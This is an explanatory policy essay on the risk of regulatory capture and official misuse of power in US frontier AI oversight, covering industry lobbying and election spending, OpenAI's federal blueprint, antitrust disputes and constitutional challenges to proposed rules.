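A regulator would also depend on AI companies for staff, because most people who know how to train or test a frontier model learned to do it at one of a few companies. Those companies pay far more than the government, and the regulator's staff could later return to them. An official who hopes for a job at one of these companies has a reason to avoid antagonizing them. Private auditors with only a handful of possible clients would have a similar incentive.

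*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that regulatory capture does not require bribery. Officials who hear mostly from engineers at the leading companies may come to see the subject as those engineers do. The paper also warns that other groups could capture an AI regulator. Lawyers, doctors and teachers may want rules that protect their work from automation. A regulator whose mandate covers only catastrophic risk would have little authority to write such rules, which is a good reason to keep the mandate narrow.

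### What experts on AI policy fear

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), the most detailed study of capture in American AI policy, suggests that the classic form of capture is the lesser worry. The researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from Congress, universities, think tanks and a foundation. They did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. They count a policy as captured only if it harms the public interest and industry influence caused it, so heavy lobbying alone does not prove capture.

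Most interviewees worried that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI rules against competitors, and one of them said that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. Most did not think companies had already captured US policy, though many were uneasy about the companies' influence.

Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, more than any other channel of influence. Companies that publish voluntary safety rules, for example, can make those rules the natural starting point for legislation. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act have since been built on frameworks that companies invented. Advocacy, which includes lobbying, came up in 13 interviews, influence through academic research in ten, and control of information in nine. These counts reflect what a small group of experts thought important and don't measure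 how much each channel changes policy. The interviews also took place before any state had passed a frontier AI law. The more recent *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes the companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law.

Stigler's arithmetic explains why an industry might block rules as readily as it writes them. In the earlier invented example of underinvestment, the developer's savings on security cost everyone else more than $1 billion a year in expected losses, or a little over $3 per American. Voters have no more reason to notice that cost than the $5 in the example above. Anyone who opposes federal oversight because companies will capture it should also ask who benefits if Congress passes nothing.

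### Lobbying and election spending

AI companies have quickly increased their lobbying from a low base. OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying spending to $2.22 million in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarizes a *Financial Times* report. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, as Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* links a jump in that quarter to the growing prospect of regulation.

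These sums are tiny for the companies. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends as much on computing and infrastructure in about 47 minutes as it spent on lobbying in six months. If lobbying works at all, the companies could buy far more influence than they do now.

Much more money went into the 2026 elections through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats. One of the two networks, Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president and the founders of a16z, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The other, Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports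 that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit tied to Public First on condition that the money not go to elections, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the super PAC $1 million.

More than a quarter of the money went to one Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. The industry money against Bores may have contributed to his defeat, but it did not elect an opponent of regulation, since the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

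The general election went worse for the networks. Most Republicans backed by either network lost. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million, its most on any competitive race, on a Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost. Democrats won control of Congress, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted the AI and cryptocurrency industries together and found that their side had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called.

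The money may still have bought influence. Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money on safe seats, where a donation cannot change the result but can earn goodwill from someone certain to vote on AI bills. Legislators elsewhere also saw what happened to Bores. That kind of deterrence doesn't show up in election results, so nobody can say how large it is.

Spending on both sides also makes this contest different from Stigler's examples, in which an industry acted together. But a company that wants rules may still be acting in its own interest. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees suggested that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law so that competitors have to match them. Anthropic supports strong rules in general, but one critic called the draft bill it circulated in the autumn much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

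### OpenAI's blueprint as a test case

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed a federal law on June 2, six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face came to light. The law would require risk evaluations, published frameworks, yearly audits, incident reports, and protection for unreleased weights and whistleblowers. Once that system is in place, Congress would override state laws on the same risks. CAISI would become a permanent agency and evaluate the most capable models before release.

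Much of this would restrain OpenAI, and some of it goes further than current federal policy, which leaves all testing voluntary. But the duties would affect some developers more than others.

| Provision | Effect on OpenAI | Effect on rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly compliance audit | Checks a framework it already has | New developers must first build a compliance system |
| CAISI evaluation before release | Compulsory, but CAISI cannot block the release | The same, with a greater burden on firms new to testing |
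| Reports of incidents with "deployed models" | Might not cover an unreleased model that breaks into another company | Open-weight developers cannot observe most incidents |
| Ban on unevaluated models in federal agencies | Small, since CAISI already tests its models | Could exclude developers that cannot get an evaluation |
| Tighter export controls on chips | Little direct cost | Slows Chinese developers |

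In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line reading for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) asked what Congress would need to make OpenAI's plan work. Khan's main concern is that Congress could override state laws in a day, but the tests, definitions and qualified auditors that the federal system needs would take years. ARI later saw the same gap in the FRONTIER Act. OpenAI's text does put the federal framework first, so the danger lies in how Congress might carry out the plan.

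The evaluation is mandatory, but CAISI could only recommend changes, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Companies would therefore have little reason to lobby for a larger CAISI budget, since an overworked CAISI would be more likely to miss its deadlines. Anthropic proposed a different system eight days later, in which the government could block or reverse the release of models that fail its tests.

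Khan considers control over measurement the most lasting source of influence. OpenAI wants CAISI to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI, but there is no agreed way to do so. CAISI would develop the method with the developers and rely on data they supply. Even if Congress passed a neutral law, companies could still shape the test that determines what counts as dangerous. Khan would let industry contribute but have CAISI publish its methods, get independent checks and keep the final say.

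OpenAI wrote that the framework should not lock "today's industry structure into law". Khan replies that audits and evaluations could still impose an entry cost on startups at the frontier, depending on where Congress sets the threshold and who pays. Khan adds that, because there are about five frontier developers, government staff could do the assessments themselves, which would avoid using auditors who depend on the companies for fees. That would reduce capture by industry but give officials more direct power over each company.

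The blueprint is better evidence of agenda-setting than of capture. OpenAI proposed real duties and rejected a blanket exemption from liability. But it was much more specific about the provisions that would benefit it, such as one national rulebook, than about the consequences for a company that causes serious harm. Congress can use such a document as testimony from an interested party. The danger is that legislators in a hurry will adopt it because nobody else has a complete draft. By July, the FRONTIER Act had departed from the blueprint by including an emergency power to stop a model.

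### The antitrust disputes

OpenAI also asked for "legal certainty" that developers may work together on safety. Khan reads this as a request for an antitrust safe harbor, a promise that the government will not treat such cooperation as collusion. Companies already have legal protection when they share narrow facts about cyberattacks. Sharing evaluation methods and lessons about releases is riskier, because competitors could use those discussions to agree on when to release models and how capable to make them.

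On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors when they publicly supported slowing AI development, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

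Antitrust law forbids agreements that restrain competition, and it also protects customers who get worse products later. But the subscribers must prove an agreement, and several executives saying similar things in public is weak proof. The Supreme Court has also long protected companies that jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would hurt competitors. The subscribers would have a stronger case if they found private promises to delay particular models.

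The dispute gives supporters of federal rules an argument, because a company that pauses when a law requires it has not conspired with anyone. A statute can therefore end a race that the companies could not end by agreement without antitrust risk. An antitrust exemption would let the companies set the terms of any agreement themselves. Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, November 2026). Such guidance could let companies share attack data, incident reports and test methods while forbidding them to discuss prices or release dates.

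### When officials misuse their power

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) observes that proposals for AI oversight rarely consider "the regulator itself as the threat". Its example is how quickly federal policy reversed in 2025, when a new president revoked his predecessor's AI order and the government turned its AI safety institute into CAISI. A power that Congress creates with one administration in mind will pass to the next.

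The clearest recent dispute over government power involved the Defense Department rather than a safety regulator. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Anthropic sued. In March, Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures and found that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while that case continued.

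Officials could already do this through federal purchasing, and they already had the export controls they used against Fable 5 in June. Refusing to create an AI regulator would not remove those powers. A new agency would still add to them, and an official who can delay a company's best model has more leverage than one who can cancel a contract.

Officials can use some of that leverage without issuing an order. In 1987 the legal scholar Fred McChesney described rent extraction, in which politicians can threaten an industry with rules to collect support from it. An AI company that fears a slow review may donate money, praise the administration or hire its friends without being asked. OpenAI waited about 12 days for officials to clear GPT-5.6, while Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 from the public. The different treatment may reflect a real difference in danger, but without a published standard,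 outsiders cannot rule out favoritism and neither company can prove it.

Officials have also shown an interest in models' political answers. A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directed agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. A government may choose what it buys, but a developer that sells the same model to everyone could change it for all its customers to meet the government's terms. The same month, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after chatbots ranked Trump poorly among recent presidents on antisemitism. The FRONTIER Act would give officials no authority over political answers, but a Secretary who controlled a company's releases could still complain to the company about them informally.

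Secret standards, such as the NSA's classified threshold for hacking ability, make regulatory capture and misuse of power easier to hide. According to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026), OpenAI would rather have the civilian CAISI in charge. A civilian agency can publish more of its reasoning, though CAISI has also kept most of its results private.

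### Constitutional objections

The First Amendment is the most likely basis for a challenge. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code, and a developer could argue that weights deserve the same protection. The comparison is uncertain because weights are numbers that no person can read as an argument. In a 2025 case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. A rule about theft or hacking ability would be easier to defend than one about opinions.

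Companies could also challenge publication requirements in court. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech. Frontier frameworks deal mainly with tests and security, which are less controversial. Requiring a confidential report to a regulator would raise fewer problems than requiring a company to state publicly that its product might kill people.

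The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders raise a due process question because they would let the Secretary of Commerce stop a model before any hearing. The Supreme Court has allowed officials to act before a hearing since at least 1908, when it let Chicago health inspectors destroy food they judged rotten, because the owner could sue afterwards. A developer would have a stronger due process claim if the order rested on a distant danger, which the bill's loose definition of an emergency might allow.

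The Constitution also limits who may hold these powers. Under the bill, the Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary for AI Security without a Senate vote, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that patent judges appointed by the Commerce Secretary could not make decisions that no superior could review. The Secretary would therefore need the power to review the Under Secretary's decisions. Private auditors are less of a problem. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court allowed a private company to help run a federal program because the agency kept the final decision. The bill similarly allows only the Secretary to stop a model.

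None of these objections is likely to defeat a carefully written law. They do favor narrow definitions, confidential reporting and prompt hearings.

### What the proposed safeguards can prevent

| Danger | Safeguard | What it can do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that shut out small rivals | Size thresholds | Exempt firms that cannot afford compliance | Large firms can lobby to raise them |
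| Hidden industry influence | Disclosure of funding | Show who pays lobbyists, researchers and campaigns | Influence through jobs, expertise and undisclosed donors |
| Auditors who serve their clients | Yearly GAO report | Give Congress a view from outside the Commerce Department | GAO can only recommend changes |
| Orders without good reason | Court review | Overturn an order that the evidence does not support | Private threats, and the first weeks of an order |
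| Emergency powers that never end | Expiry after 45 or 90 days | Force officials to justify each renewal | Repeated renewals |

The thresholds protect small firms well, but officials could raise them and not lower them, so a captured official could use them only to weaken the law. A large developer that wanted to escape the licensed auditors would have to persuade one Under Secretary to raise a spending figure and justify the increase in public. Congress could bar increases from exempting a developer already covered unless tests show that its models pose little danger.

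Disclosure is the safeguard with the most obvious gap. Build American AI, a nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future, does not have to name its donors, according to Citation Needed's spending tracker. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and that a watchdog alleges this broke federal disclosure rules. A frontier AI law could at least require auditors, outside researchers and advisory board members to declare money from developers. Wei and colleagues also recommend independent funding and more technical staff in government, which would reduce the need for industry's help.

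Court review and expiry dates protect a company that receives an order, but they don't help when officials fail to issue an order they should have. If a Secretary ignored an auditor's warning about a model from a politically friendly company, no judge would see the case. The twice-yearly reports to Congress would cover the use of the emergency power, so a refusal to use it might never appear in them. Congress could close this gap by requiring the Secretary to answer each warning in writing within a few days and send a copy to the committees that oversee the department.

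A regulator with wide discretion can respond to new evidence, but it can also favor friends, and the industry has more reason to try to influence it. A fixed public rule, such as one requiring a set level of security for any model that completes a given test attack, leaves less room for favoritism and industry influence. Someone still has to update the test as models improve, and the companies will want to help write the new one. Open comment on each change, published reasons and a waiting period before officials take industry jobs would make the companies' influence easier to see and somewhat harder to gain.
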